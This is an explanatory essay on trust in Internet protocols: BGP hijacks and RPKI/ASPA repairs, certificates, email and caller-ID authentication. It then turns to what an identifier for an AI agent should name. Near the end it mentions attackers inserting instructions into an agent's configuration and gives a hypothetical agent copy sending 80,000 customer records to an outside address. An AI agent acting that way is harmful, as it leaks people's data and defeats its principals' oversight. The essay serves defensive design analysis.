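# Trust in computer networks and how it might be rebuilt for autonomous AI agents

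## What does it mean for a network to run on trust?

Trust in a computer network is a participant's reliance on another party to act as expected, when the participant would lose something if that party did not. The Internet depends heavily on trust. Engineers wrote many of its basic protocols (the agreed rules by which machines exchange messages) for a small community whose members mostly wanted the same things, and under those protocols a machine acts on whatever information another machine sends it. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions online with little step-by-step human direction, have reopened the question of how much of this trust is safe.

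Routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, are a clear example of running on trust. The Internet consists of many separately run networks, and each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. Murphy (2006) pointed out in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* that BGP itself has no mechanism for checking whether a network has the authority to announce those addresses. Two neighbouring routers can share a secret that stops outsiders from inserting messages between them, but this doesn't help when the legitimate neighbour sends the false announcement.

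A mail server relies on trust in much the same way. Under SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, the sending program states who the message is from. Klensin (2008) concedes in *SMTP*, the protocol's standard, that even fairly casual users can forge a message well enough to trick a naive recipient. Engineers have since partly fixed this weakness in both routing and email.

Websites have to rely on visitors' descriptions of themselves. A browser generally identifies itself by sending a line of text called the User-Agent header with each request, as WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints* explains, and the visitor's software can put anything there. Respectable software has reasons to misstate its identity too. In 2010, a contributor to a mailing list run by the W3C, the web's main standards body, reported that Google's Chrome had to include the name of a rival browser, Safari, for websites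 to work properly. A site that blocks visitors by this header stops programs that name themselves honestly but misses scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk), which send a browser's text, as http.dev's *User-Agent* notes.

### Reliability and trustworthiness

Clark and Blumenthal (2011), in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design*, argue that problems of trust are distinct from equipment failures. Reliability is a technical property: a reliable component operates correctly under specified circumstances. Trustworthiness is whether a party deserves the reliance others place in it, which depends on its interests as well as its equipment. A mail server can run for years without losing a message and still be untrustworthy if the company that owns it sells information from the messages.

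Clark and Blumenthal give a milder example. A hotel guest tries to send mail through a server she has chosen, and the hotel's network redirects the connection to its own server. The hotel means to help, since some mail servers refuse connections from distant networks, and the mail probably arrives. But the hotel, rather than the guest, has decided who handles her mail.

Trust is the act of relying on another party, and people can trust parties that do not deserve it. They can also trust a party for one job but not another. For example, a user may rely on a router to forward packets (the small units into which networks divide data) but not to keep them private. Sometimes people have little choice. An employee uses her company's mail server because policy requires it, whatever she thinks of the monitoring.

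### Careful file transfer

The best-known principle of Internet design implies an answer to the question of whom to trust. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked which jobs a network should do and which it should leave to the programs at either end. Their main example is "careful file transfer", which means moving a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damage. The disk at A may misread the file. The software, processor or memory of either machine may make a mistake in copying it. The network may drop, alter or duplicate packets. Either computer may crash halfway.

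Saltzer and colleagues propose checking the copy once, at the end, instead of reinforcing every step of the transfer. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number calculated from the whole contents, which almost certainly changes if the contents do) and sends it to computer A. A compares this with the checksum of the original, and if the two differ, the transfer starts again.

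A guarantee of perfect delivery from the network's engineers would remove only the network's own errors. The disk could still misread and the software could still miscopy, so the file-transfer program would still need its final check, and with that check the guarantee would add nothing to correctness. This is the end-to-end argument: a function that only the programs at the ends can complete belongs there, and a partial version inside the network is justified only if it improves performance.

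If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of *n* messages arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for 100 messages and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. Some error correction inside the network is therefore worthwhile for performance, but trying to make it perfect is not.

One network at M.I.T. ran a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that joined its local networks, and programmers took this to mean that the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and it corrupted some of an operating system's source files that programmers had repeatedly sent through it. The owners had to correct the files by hand from old printed listings.

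Saltzer and colleagues made the same case about encryption, already using the word "trusted". If the network encrypts data for its users, they must trust it to manage the secret keys. The data is also unencrypted once it reaches the target machine, and the application still has to check that the message is authentic.

Clark and Blumenthal return to the file transfer example to ask what makes a transfer careful. They imagine a woman in St. Louis who wants to move a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She has the San Francisco machine send her a checksum of the file, orders the transfer, and then compares that checksum with one the Boston machine computes from its copy. This guards against damage in transit, but not against a Boston computer that deliberately corrupts the file and returns the checksum of the correct version, because the two checksums would still match. She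 could add more checks, but each would run on some machine whose answers she has to accept. They conclude that a careful process always includes some components that its user trusts and that deserve that trust.

The original argument assumed that the computers at the ends were sound and that the two ends wanted the same result. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2001), Blumenthal and Clark observed that the argument's examples took willing cooperation for granted, and that this had become less realistic as users grew more numerous and varied. Someone who runs an email program wants to receive mail in general but may not want a particular message. An end-to-end checksum confirms only that a message arrived unaltered, so it does not protect the recipient from a virus the message carries.

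### From end-to-end to trust-to-trust

Clark and Blumenthal revise the end-to-end argument by placing a function wherever the principal can trust someone to do it properly, rather than at the end points of the communication. They call the result the "trust-to-trust" argument. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf another party acts. The woman in St. Louis is the principal of the file transfer, though both ends of it are far from her.

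The new version accounts for designs that did not fit the old one well. Email has always passed through servers in the middle, because sender and recipient may not be online at the same time. Its designers expected every server along the way to meet a high standard, instead of including end-to-end confirmation of delivery. Spam and virus filtering often happens on a server too. The server can recognise a bulk mailing because it sees mail for many people, and it can stop a virus before it reaches a computer with a weakness that the owner cannot fix. If the recipient has chosen that server, Clark and Blumenthal count it as part of her end.

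The arrangement breaks down when the server is bad and the user has nowhere else to go. In one account, a volunteer spent two years in Africa with an email server that often crashed or lost messages. The provider's policies and prices kept customers from switching to another server, so it had little incentive to improve. The users began numbering their emails in the subject lines and writing back to acknowledge the numbers they had received. They were doing by hand the final check used in careful file transfer. This check relied on the users' trust in each other, and it would have failed if a correspondent had lied about what had arrived.

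People disagree about how far the principal's choice should settle the matter. When engineers proposed a standard for delegating functions to servers inside the network, the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the design of Internet standards, agreed that one of the ends must explicitly put any such server in place. But it also wanted the people at the ends to have technical means of detecting misbehaviour by the server. Clark and Blumenthal see this second request as a habit left over from when users were experts. They argue that most people cannot verify what a program does, whether it runs on a server or on their own machine, and so choose by a general judgement of the provider. They are surely right about most people, but a check can be useful even if few users perform it. If the design includes a means of checking, a few experts can catch a provider cheating and warn the rest.

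In the remaining case, the two principals distrust each other, and Clark and Blumenthal describe two responses. Each side can protect itself well enough that the other can do it no serious harm, and then deal cautiously. Or both can turn to a third party that each of them trusts. An instant-messaging service, for example, relays every message, so its users never learn each other's network addresses and cannot attack each other directly. A credit-card company stays out of the conversation between shopper and merchant, but makes the sale possible by taking on some of the risk. In their view, it matters little whether the third party handles the messages, since both sides depend on it either way. They warn that the third party can become a new weak point, and they leave open whether designers should generally prefer this approach to self-defence.

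### Keys, signatures and certificates

Digital certificate providers, like the credit-card company, are third parties that do not take part in the conversation. Understanding what they contribute requires a little cryptography.

A participant's computer generates two very large, mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation, provided the keys are large enough and the method is sound. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the message and the private key to compute another number, the digital signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can run a check that succeeds only if the private key produced that signature for that exact message, so changing even one character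 makes the check fail.

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the private key signed the message. It does not prove that the message is true or that nobody has stolen a copy of the key. It also does not prove that the message was signed recently, since anyone can keep an old signed message and send it again. To check who is at the other end now, a party sends a fresh random number and asks the other side to sign it.

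Klensin regards signatures on the message itself as the only real security for email. They remain valid no matter how many servers handle the message, whereas a check between two servers generally covers only the transfer between them.

A public key does not by itself show who owns it, so an impostor can generate a key pair and claim that the public key belongs to a bank. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, such as the bank's web address. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that both sides accept. To check it, the user's software needs the authority's public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on. The chain has to stop at a key that the software accepts without further proof. Such a key, or the authority that holds it, is called a trust anchor.

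Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trust anchors installed, so most people have never chosen or seen one. They rely on the software's maker to have picked authorities that check who holds a key before signing a certificate for it. Cryptography can extend trust from a few known keys to millions of unknown ones, but it cannot establish that the holders of those first few keys deserve trust.

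### An agent books a flight

Suppose a traveller, Ana, asks an AI agent to book her a flight from Lisbon to Oslo for less than €300. Ana is the principal. The company that runs the agent is its operator, though if Ana ran the software herself, she would be both principal and operator. The airline's website is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept the agent's requests.

The first step is identification, in which the agent presents an identifier (a name, key or address by which the airline can recognise it again). At this point the identifier is only a claim, and it can be faked as easily as a User-Agent header. Whether it should refer to the AI model, the running copy or the company is a separate question. The next step, authentication, checks that the agent controls the identifier. The airline sends a random number, the agent's software signs it, and the airline verifies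 the signature with the public key in the agent's certificate. The last step is authorisation, in which the airline decides what the authenticated agent may do. It might let any authenticated agent search for fares but let only some of them buy.

This agent may buy a ticket for Ana only if she has delegated that authority to it. In delegation, a principal grants another party limited authority, and both remain visible as separate parties. Here, Ana allows the agent to buy one ticket, on one route, below a set price. If she had given it her airline password instead, the booking might have gone through just as smoothly, but the airline would have seen only Ana, and the agent could have done anything her account allows. When a system has no way to show that one party is acting on behalf of another, an honest delegate looks the same as an impostor. Email has long had a version of this problem.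 Klensin calls efforts to stop people from putting other users' addresses in the sender field "largely misguided", partly because one person may legitimately send mail on behalf of another.

Attribution means linking an action to the agent, operator or principal responsible for it, and it usually matters after something has gone wrong. For example, Ana might find an airline ticket she insists she never ordered. She may have forgotten, the agent may have misread her request, or a thief may have copied the agent's private key. If a thief used the key, the signature would still have passed verification, and the airline's records would link the purchase to the wrong party.

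### What "zero trust" removes

Security engineers often describe their aim as "zero trust". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes an aim much narrower than doing without trust altogether. Organisations traditionally defended the edge of their internal network and gave authenticated users inside it access to a broad collection of resources. An intruder who got past the edge could then move from machine to machine unhindered. Under zero trust, being on the internal network is no longer enough to show that a party is trustworthy. The system authenticates the user and the device, decides separately what they may do, grants access one session at a time, and limits that access to what the task needs.

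Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting. Some trusted area remains, and they accept that they can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it. The organisation still relies on the component that makes access decisions and on the credentials users present, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process and stolen credentials among the threats.

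Their principles also cover only work inside an organisation or with its partners. They exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing services, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. An airline can require its own staff to register their laptops, but it cannot impose such a rule on an agent from an operator it has never heard of.

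## How did trusting protocols fail, and how well were they repaired?

Nobody can impose rules on the whole Internet the way an organisation imposes zero trust on its own staff and machines. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Internet had more than 77,600 separately run networks in March 2025. Each is called an autonomous system (AS) and has its own number, so YouTube's network is AS36561. Engineers have spent decades trying to add checks to a protocol that all these networks already use. Websites, email and telephone calls have gone through similar repairs.

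### How a route spreads

Networks hold addresses in blocks, each written as its first address, a slash and a number. An ordinary (IPv4) address has 32 binary digits, and the number after the slash is how many of them stay the same throughout the block. A /22 fixes 22 digits and leaves ten free, which makes 1,024 addresses. A /24 has only 256, so engineers call it "more specific" than a /22.

To make a block reachable, the network that holds it announces the block to its neighbours with its own AS number attached. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the front and passes it on. A distant router receives the block with a list of AS numbers, called the path, in which the last number is the origin. The router sends traffic for those addresses back along the path.

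Routers often receive several routes to the same address block and have to choose between them. *A path forward* (Clark, Testart and colleagues, 2024) explains that money usually comes first. A network prefers a route through a customer, who pays it, then one through a peer, with whom it exchanges traffic for free, and lastly one through a provider, whom it has to pay. If routes are equal on this measure, the network generally chooses the shorter path.

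None of this matters when the blocks differ in size, because the router then picks the smallest block that contains the destination, regardless of path length or who announced it. Operators use this rule to steer traffic, for example by announcing a whole block everywhere and one piece of it over a particular link. It also lets a network take the traffic for a piece of somebody else's block just by announcing that piece.

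### The YouTube hijack

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's Internet providers to block YouTube. The obvious method is to have routers drop traffic to YouTube's addresses. Pakistan Telecom instead set up its own machines with those addresses, according to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a blog post written the same day.

*YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs what followed. YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, which runs from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, the part of that range containing the website's three addresses, and its provider PCCW Global passed the announcement to the rest of the world. In RIPE NCC's records, the announcement reached its full spread within two minutes. Routers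 that held both routes picked the /24 and sent traffic meant for YouTube to Pakistan.

YouTube responded 80 minutes later by announcing the same /24. Routers now chose between two routes to the same block using their ordinary preferences, and Pakistan Telecom kept some of the traffic. Eleven minutes after that, YouTube announced the two halves of the /24 as /25s, which would take precedence at any router that received them. But the /25s reached only 21 of the networks that supply RIPE NCC with data, while the /24 reached 105. Many operators discard anything smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables short. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes.

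Pakistan Telecom wanted to block a website in Pakistan, and PCCW failed to check its customer's announcement. Nobody had broken into anything. An account on CircleID, a website about Internet infrastructure, describes BGP's trust as transitive, since other networks trusted PCCW, which had trusted Pakistan Telecom.

### Checking the origin

The main repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a public database of signed records about who holds which addresses. Its trust anchors are the five regional registries that allocate addresses. The holder of a block signs a Route Origin Authorisation (ROA), which names the AS that may originate the block. The ROA can also set a maximum length, which limits how specific a piece of the block that AS may announce. Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive, a process called route origin validation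 (ROV).

An announcement is valid if a ROA matches it, invalid if ROAs cover the block but none matches, and "not found" if no ROA covers the block. Networks that enforce the check drop invalid routes and accept the rest.

RPKI was not yet a working system in 2008. Suppose it had been, and that YouTube had signed a ROA for its /22 with AS36561 as the origin and a maximum length of 22.

| Announcement | Last AS in the path | Result |
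|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 from YouTube | 36561 | Valid |
| 208.65.153.0/24 from Pakistan Telecom | 17557 | Invalid (wrong origin, and too specific) |
| 208.65.153.0/24 from YouTube, as an emergency response | 36561 | Invalid (too specific) |
| 208.65.152.0/22 from an attacker who writes YouTube's number at the end of the path | 36561 | Valid |

If PCCW had enforced the check, the hijack would have stopped at the first network outside Pakistan. In the third row, though, YouTube would have had to sign a new ROA before its own countermeasure could work. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) measured a delay of 60 to 120 minutes before such a change takes full effect.

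The last row shows the biggest hole in origin validation. An attacker who runs AS64500 can send its provider an announcement with the path "64500 36561", as if YouTube were its neighbour. The announcement passes because the check looks only at the block and the last number in the path. Both are correct, but anyone can write that number. Because the forged route is for the same block as the real one, only routers that happen to prefer it will use it. But if YouTube's ROA had allowed pieces as small as a /24 while YouTube announced only the /22, the attacker could have announced a /24 with the same forged ending. That route would have passed the check, and nearly every router would have used it.

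Something close to this happened to Amazon in August 2022, when attackers took over a /24 that hosted a cryptocurrency service. Clark and colleagues say that Amazon's ROAs permitted the smaller block and more than one origin. The attacker had also entered the block in an older routing database that doesn't authenticate its entries, which helped persuade upstream providers to accept the route. The ROV standard had warned that the system should be regarded "more as a protection against misconfiguration than as true 'security'".

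### How far the origin check has spread

Signing ROAs and enforcing them are separate jobs, and networks have done far more of the signing. *Trust Zones* (Clark and claffy, 2020) reports that ROAs protected about 19 per cent of the address space in October 2020. By early 2026, 60.3 per cent of IPv4 routes worldwide were valid, according to *Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026). China's coverage then rose from 4 per cent to 81 per cent between April and July, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the traffic-monitoring company Kentik.

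Enforcement is harder to measure because networks don't generally disclose it. Chung's team published deliberately wrong ROAs for its own network, then watched which other networks lost contact with it. Of the 21,827 networks they measured, 2,942 (13 per cent) were fully protected. Only 1,127 of these (5 per cent of the total) did their own filtering, and the other protected networks were behind a provider that filtered for them. Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner, in *SoK*, cite measurements in which 27 per cent of networks validate routes.

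Both figures understate enforcement, because a few very large networks carry much of the world's traffic. Clark and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 top-level networks they could measure were dropping invalid routes. Kentik's data suggest that an invalid route rarely reaches more than a third of the Internet.

An incident in June 2026 closely resembled the YouTube hijack, but with the repair in place. India ordered a temporary block on the messaging service Telegram over exam fraud, and the carrier Rcom announced Telegram's addresses in order to discard the traffic. The announcements leaked abroad. Telegram had signed ROAs for all its routes, and Madory (2026) reports in *When Local Blocks Go Global* that only 1.6 per cent of Kentik's sources saw one of the main hijacked blocks. Telegram responded by announcing more specific routes, as YouTube had, and hours later Rcom hijacked those too.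 Some users outside India still lost service. Madory argues that Rcom's one international provider and two other Indian networks could have contained the leak by filtering.

Partial enforcement can hide a hijack from its victims. When a provider drops a false route, its customers never see it, but their traffic still crosses other networks on the way to its destination. A network that doesn't filter may hold the false route and divert the traffic, while the customers' routing tables look normal. Chen and colleagues call this stealthy hijacking. They found 318 high-confidence incidents in two months of 2025, though many instances of the pattern looked like clumsy engineering rather than attacks. In their model of the whole Internet, a stealthy hijack succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time. They add that the same traffic would have been open to hijacking without ROV. Without it, though, the victim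 would have had a chance to notice.

### Checking the path

BGPsec, which became a standard in 2017, addresses the forged path. Each router signs the announcement along with the number of the AS that will receive it next, so the signatures form a chain. An attacker can't write "64500 36561" without a signature from YouTube on an announcement addressed to AS64500. But hardly anyone uses BGPsec. Every network on the path has to take part, every router needs its own certified key, and routers have to do much more computation.

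Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a lighter-weight approach. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI. A normal route climbs from customer to provider, crosses between peers at most once, and then descends from provider to customer. A route that descends and then climbs again is a leak. A customer has passed one provider's routes on to another provider, and may be attracting traffic it can't carry. A router can use the lists to check each step of the path.

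In the forged example, AS64500's provider would look up YouTube's list, find that AS64500 isn't on it, and reject the route. If YouTube had published no list, the result would be "unknown". *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating unknown routes like valid ones.

BGPsec verifies that an announcement travelled the path it lists, but it doesn't catch leaked routes, because their signatures would be valid. ASPA catches leaks and many forgeries, but it doesn't stop a network's own providers from forging paths for it. Azimov and colleagues think such forgery is unrealistic, since a provider normally has a contract with its customer and the customer can leave. ASPA therefore relies on contract law to deter forgery by providers.

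ASPA was still a draft in August 2026, although networks can already publish their lists. The number that had done so rose from 87 to 556, about half a per cent of all networks, during 2025, according to *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (Snijders, 2026). By July 2026 the share was 2.54 per cent, according to figures from the carrier Hurricane Electric quoted in *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (Ipregistry, 2026).

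### Web certificates

Before signing most website certificates, an authority checks only that the applicant controls the web address at the time. Almost any authority that a browser trusts can sign for almost any web address, so a site's security depends on authorities it has never dealt with.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of around 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran, while their browsers reported a secure connection to Google. But Google's own browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the authorities that could sign for Google, and the deception came to light when one user in Iran saw Chrome's warning and asked about it on a support forum. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from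 their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

Certificate Transparency was the main technical response. Authorities submit certificates to public logs designed so that nobody can quietly delete an entry, and major browsers refuse certificates that lack proof of submission. As Clark and claffy put it, an authority can still issue a rogue certificate but can't do so secretly. However, a false certificate works until somebody reads the logs. Clark and claffy cite a study that found 379 cases of error or misconduct by authorities between 2008 and 2019, of which 30 were probable or confirmed rogue certificates.

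The web repair also depends on the routing repair, because a certificate authority usually tests whether an applicant controls a domain by connecting to it over the Internet. In February 2022, attackers hijacked the routes of a South Korean cryptocurrency platform and answered the authority's check themselves. They obtained a certificate for the platform's domain and stole about $1.9 million.

### Email senders

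Three standards let a receiving mail server check the domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) that a message claims to come from. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list. Legitimate messages fail this check when they are forwarded through another server. SPF also covers only the return address that servers use between themselves, which can differ from the "From" line that the reader sees.

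With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain signs the message, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key from the domain's records. The signature usually survives forwarding but breaks if a mailing list adds a footer. DKIM alone doesn't require the signing domain to match the "From" line, so a spammer can put a bank's address there and still give the message a valid signature from the spammer's own domain.

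The third standard, DMARC, closes that gap. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes whether receivers should do nothing about failures, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. Many owners chose the first option, partly because a strict policy can block legitimate mail. In 2014, when Yahoo told receivers to reject failures, its users' messages to mailing lists began bouncing.

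A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the server or signed the message. It doesn't show who wrote the message, and it doesn't stop a fraudster who registers a domain that looks like the bank's and sets up all three standards correctly. Clark and claffy note that some companies that sell domain names will create lookalikes on demand.

### Telephone callers

Caller ID has much the same problem. Internet telephony lets the caller's equipment set the number the recipient sees, and fraudsters use local numbers or those of banks. The United States required large telephone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN by mid-2021. Under it, the originating provider signs a statement about the number, and the recipient's provider checks the signature.

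The statement carries one of three attestation levels. Under A, or full attestation, the provider knows its customer and vouches for the customer's right to use the number. Under B, the provider knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. Under C, the provider is only passing on a call from another network, perhaps from abroad, and vouches for neither the caller nor the number. Signatures also get lost when a call crosses older, non-Internet equipment.

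Even an A doesn't show why somebody is calling, and it is only as reliable as the provider that gives it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local party figure who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the provider that originated the calls, had signed them with an A, and later paid $1 million to settle the regulator's case. The signature did make it easier to find out who had vouched for the calls, and this may prove to be the system's more useful function.

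### Who pays and who benefits

A network that signs a ROA gains nothing until other networks enforce it. Enforcing ROAs protects a network's own traffic, but much of the benefit goes to the owners of the addresses, while the network has to do the work and risk cutting off its own customers by mistake. Clark and colleagues point out that about 85 per cent of networks have no customers and often few staff. These networks may reasonably decide to wait.

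Some obstacles were legal. The North American registry long required holders of old address blocks to agree that they had no property rights in them before they could sign ROAs, but it dropped the clause in 2022. *Are We Actually There?* (Shulman, Vogel and Waidner, 2026) reports that the White House, in a September 2024 roadmap, called RPKI mature and blamed its slow adoption largely on poor understanding and low priority. That explanation seems incomplete, because an operator could understand RPKI perfectly and still conclude that most of the benefit would go to someone else.

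In 2011, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg simulated a way around this, in which regulators would make a few of the largest networks adopt path validation and prefer secure routes. Those networks would attract traffic, and others would do the same to win it back. Clark and colleagues recount that later work found a flaw in the plan, because a large network would still choose an insecure route through a paying customer over a secure one through a peer.

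Being attacked motivates networks more reliably. Twitter signed ROAs for all its routes after a provider in Myanmar hijacked some of them in 2021, and Madory credits those ROAs with limiting a similar leak from Russia a year later.

### Trust zones

Clark and claffy conclude from this history that engineers should stop looking for a global fix. Criminals run some networks, and they won't adopt a protocol that stops them or will adopt it in bad faith. A group of networks can instead form what Clark and claffy call a zone of trust, in which they agree on stricter practices, check that members follow them, and treat outside traffic with suspicion. In their view the web already has such a zone, since browser makers decide which certificate authorities to accept.

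Clark and colleagues worked out the routing version in 2024, using only what ordinary routers can already do. Each member checks that a directly attached customer is entitled to its AS number and address block. It drops announcements it knows to be false, tags the ones it has checked as VERIFIED, and forwards uncertain ones untagged. Members strip the tag from anything that arrives from outside. They must prefer a tagged route to an untagged one for the same block, so an attacker's forged path may still enter the zone, but members will choose the real, tagged route over it.

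The zone is attractive because a network can buy protection by choosing a provider inside it, which gives providers something to sell. It could also build on MANRS, a voluntary scheme in which networks promise good routing practices. In May 2024, MANRS already had a connected core of 581 members. That core and the networks attached directly to it made up more than a third of the active Internet.

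The proposal may not work. The preference rule would sometimes require a member to turn down a route through a paying customer, which is where the earlier plan failed. The rule also compares only routes to the same block, so owners would still need tight ROAs to keep out forged routes to smaller pieces of it. Members might also break their promises. When claffy's research group, CAIDA, tested whether networks blocked traffic with false source addresses, it found no evidence that those that had promised to do so were more likely to do it properly. Clark and claffy accept that promises are not enough and make outside measurement a condition of membership, since without it membership would show only that a network claims to be careful.

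### Was security neglected?

The danger of false routing information was known before BGP was designed. In 1982 Eric Rosen, describing a predecessor of BGP, warned programmers to bear in mind that a gateway could send false information and that traffic might then never arrive, but that protocol got no defence against it. Even so, one view is that the original engineers didn't think about attackers. Aftab Siddiqui of the Internet Society told Communications of the ACM that they designed BGP "on the premise that everybody trusts each other".

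Clark, who helped design the Internet, gives a more specific account with claffy. The designers did expect malicious users, and left the computers at the ends to protect themselves because trusting the network to do it seemed unrealistic. They did not expect adversaries to run parts of the network itself, so they left addresses, routes and names without authentication.

In their defence, the designers also point to the limits of cryptography at the time. Vint Cerf, who designed the Internet's core protocols with Robert Kahn, has said that public-key methods were too new when they did the work, and that the secure version he helped develop for the US government used classified technology. Others add that compulsory encryption would have made the early network too slow and cumbersome for anyone to adopt.

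This argument is persuasive for the core protocols, which Cerf and Kahn published in outline in 1974, two years before the first public paper on public-key cryptography. It is weaker for BGP, which dates from 1989. The mathematics was well known by then, though patents, export controls and slow processors still made it hard to use. The fate of BGPsec suggests that the worry about adoption was justified, but BGPsec needed adoption by tens of thousands of networks that already had a working protocol. A secure protocol in 1989 would have needed far fewer networks to adopt it.

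### Lessons for later repairs

When a cryptographic check blocks an attack, attackers turn to deceiving whoever issues the credentials or opens the account. In July 2025, someone used forged documents and a lookalike domain name to impersonate a small Indonesian Internet provider, and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect them under the provider's AS number. Using that number, they briefly hijacked addresses belonging to the Latin American registry, spoofing the origins so that the routes would not show up as invalid. *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), a case study from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, says that the attacker did not bypass RPKI. The carrier had failed to verify its customer's identity, a check on which the trust-zone proposal depends.

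A repair also needs to fail safely. Networks accept "not found" routes, which leaves unregistered blocks exposed, but Snijders defended the choice in a comment on the APNIC article, arguing that if a registry lost all its ROAs by mistake, a stricter rule would cut off everyone who relied on them. Accepting these routes doesn't help when the records exist but are wrong. In January 2024 a hacker logged in to the registry account of Orange España, a large Spanish provider, with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its RPKI settings so that many of its real routes became invalid. Networks that enforced the check dropped those routes. Kentik (2025) calls the resulting outage the first use of ROV for a denial of service. The attack was possible only because enforcement had become common.

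Fixes that were adopted quickly usually had someone with leverage pushing for them. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three email standards in 2024. China's national registry signed most of the country's ROAs in about three months. Browser makers could make every certificate authority use public logs because a certificate that browsers reject is worthless. This pressure solves the problem of who goes first, but it lets a few companies and registries decide who counts as trustworthy. Clark and claffy think the browser makers have done this job fairly well, but could not say what recourse a certificate authority has if browser makers drop it unfairly.

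## What exactly would an identifier for an AI agent identify?

The repairs to routing, the web and email all started from names whose meaning was already settled. AS36561 meant YouTube's network, whatever equipment the company was using, and engineers only had to work out how to check who was using the number. Engineers haven't agreed on what a name for an AI agent would refer to. When Ana's agent contacts the airline, "the agent" could mean the AI model that makes its decisions, the travel assistant a company built around that model, the program running on one of the company's servers, the copy working for Ana, or the permission she gave it.

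### Five candidates

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent, the running process and the grant of authority, and argues that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes another candidate, the agent instance.

A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Two companies using the same weights are running the same model, even if one sells flights and the other drafts contracts. Developers often publish a model card describing the training data, intended uses and test results, but an outsider can't use the card to confirm which model is answering a request. A hash (a kind of checksum that is extremely hard to forge) identifies the weights exactly, but only someone with the weights can compute it.

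The configured agent is the model plus the system prompt (its standing instructions), tools and credentials that its operator has set up. Otsuka and colleagues think most identity weaknesses arise here, because an attacker can insert new instructions or steal the credentials without changing the model.

The running process is one execution of the program on a particular machine. Companies with large computer systems already issue short-lived certificates to processes so that the processes can recognise each other. Such a certificate shows which program is connecting, but not what the model inside it will do.

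Chan and colleagues define an agent instance as the model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. An instance does not always correspond to a single running process, because one piece of hardware may handle requests from several instances in the same batch, and an instance can move to another machine and keep its history.

The grant records what a principal has allowed the agent to do. Otsuka and colleagues consider it somewhat different in kind from the others, because a model, a configured agent or a process can each hold one.

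| Candidate | Typical artefact | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model card, hash of the weights | Until the developer retrains it |
| Configured agent | Agent card (a published description), hash of the system prompt | A session or task, or longer if nobody edits the configuration |
| Running process | Short-lived certificate | Often minutes or hours |
| Agent instance | Agent ID (a proposal) | As long as its session, task or history continues |
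| Grant of authority | Token naming the principal and the agent | Whatever the grant allows |

### The program or the copy?

The web's existing identifier for programs doesn't fit neatly with any of these candidates. OAuth, a standard nearly two decades old, lets a program use a person's account on another service without learning their password. The developer registers the program with the service and receives a client identifier. When Ana approves a request, the service issues the program an access token, a string that the program sends with its later requests.

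A client identifier shows which registered program is running, but not which copy. McGuinness points out in *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* that this problem is older than AI agents. Microsoft's Office programs use a small set of client identifiers across millions of devices, and Microsoft tells the copies apart with its own signals, which outsiders can't rely on. That was tolerable for long-lived programs, but an agent platform may start and stop thousands of copies within seconds, and some of those copies start others.

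McGuinness imagines a company that uses a vendor's "planner-agent". One copy, acting for an employee named Alice, sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The log shows a valid token, Alice's approval and the client identifier, but not which of the vendor's thousands of copies made the call or whether another copy had started it. The vendor may therefore have to shut down the agent for every customer. If the token had also identified the copy, the vendor could have revoked only that one, though McGuinness accepts that this wouldn't recover the records.

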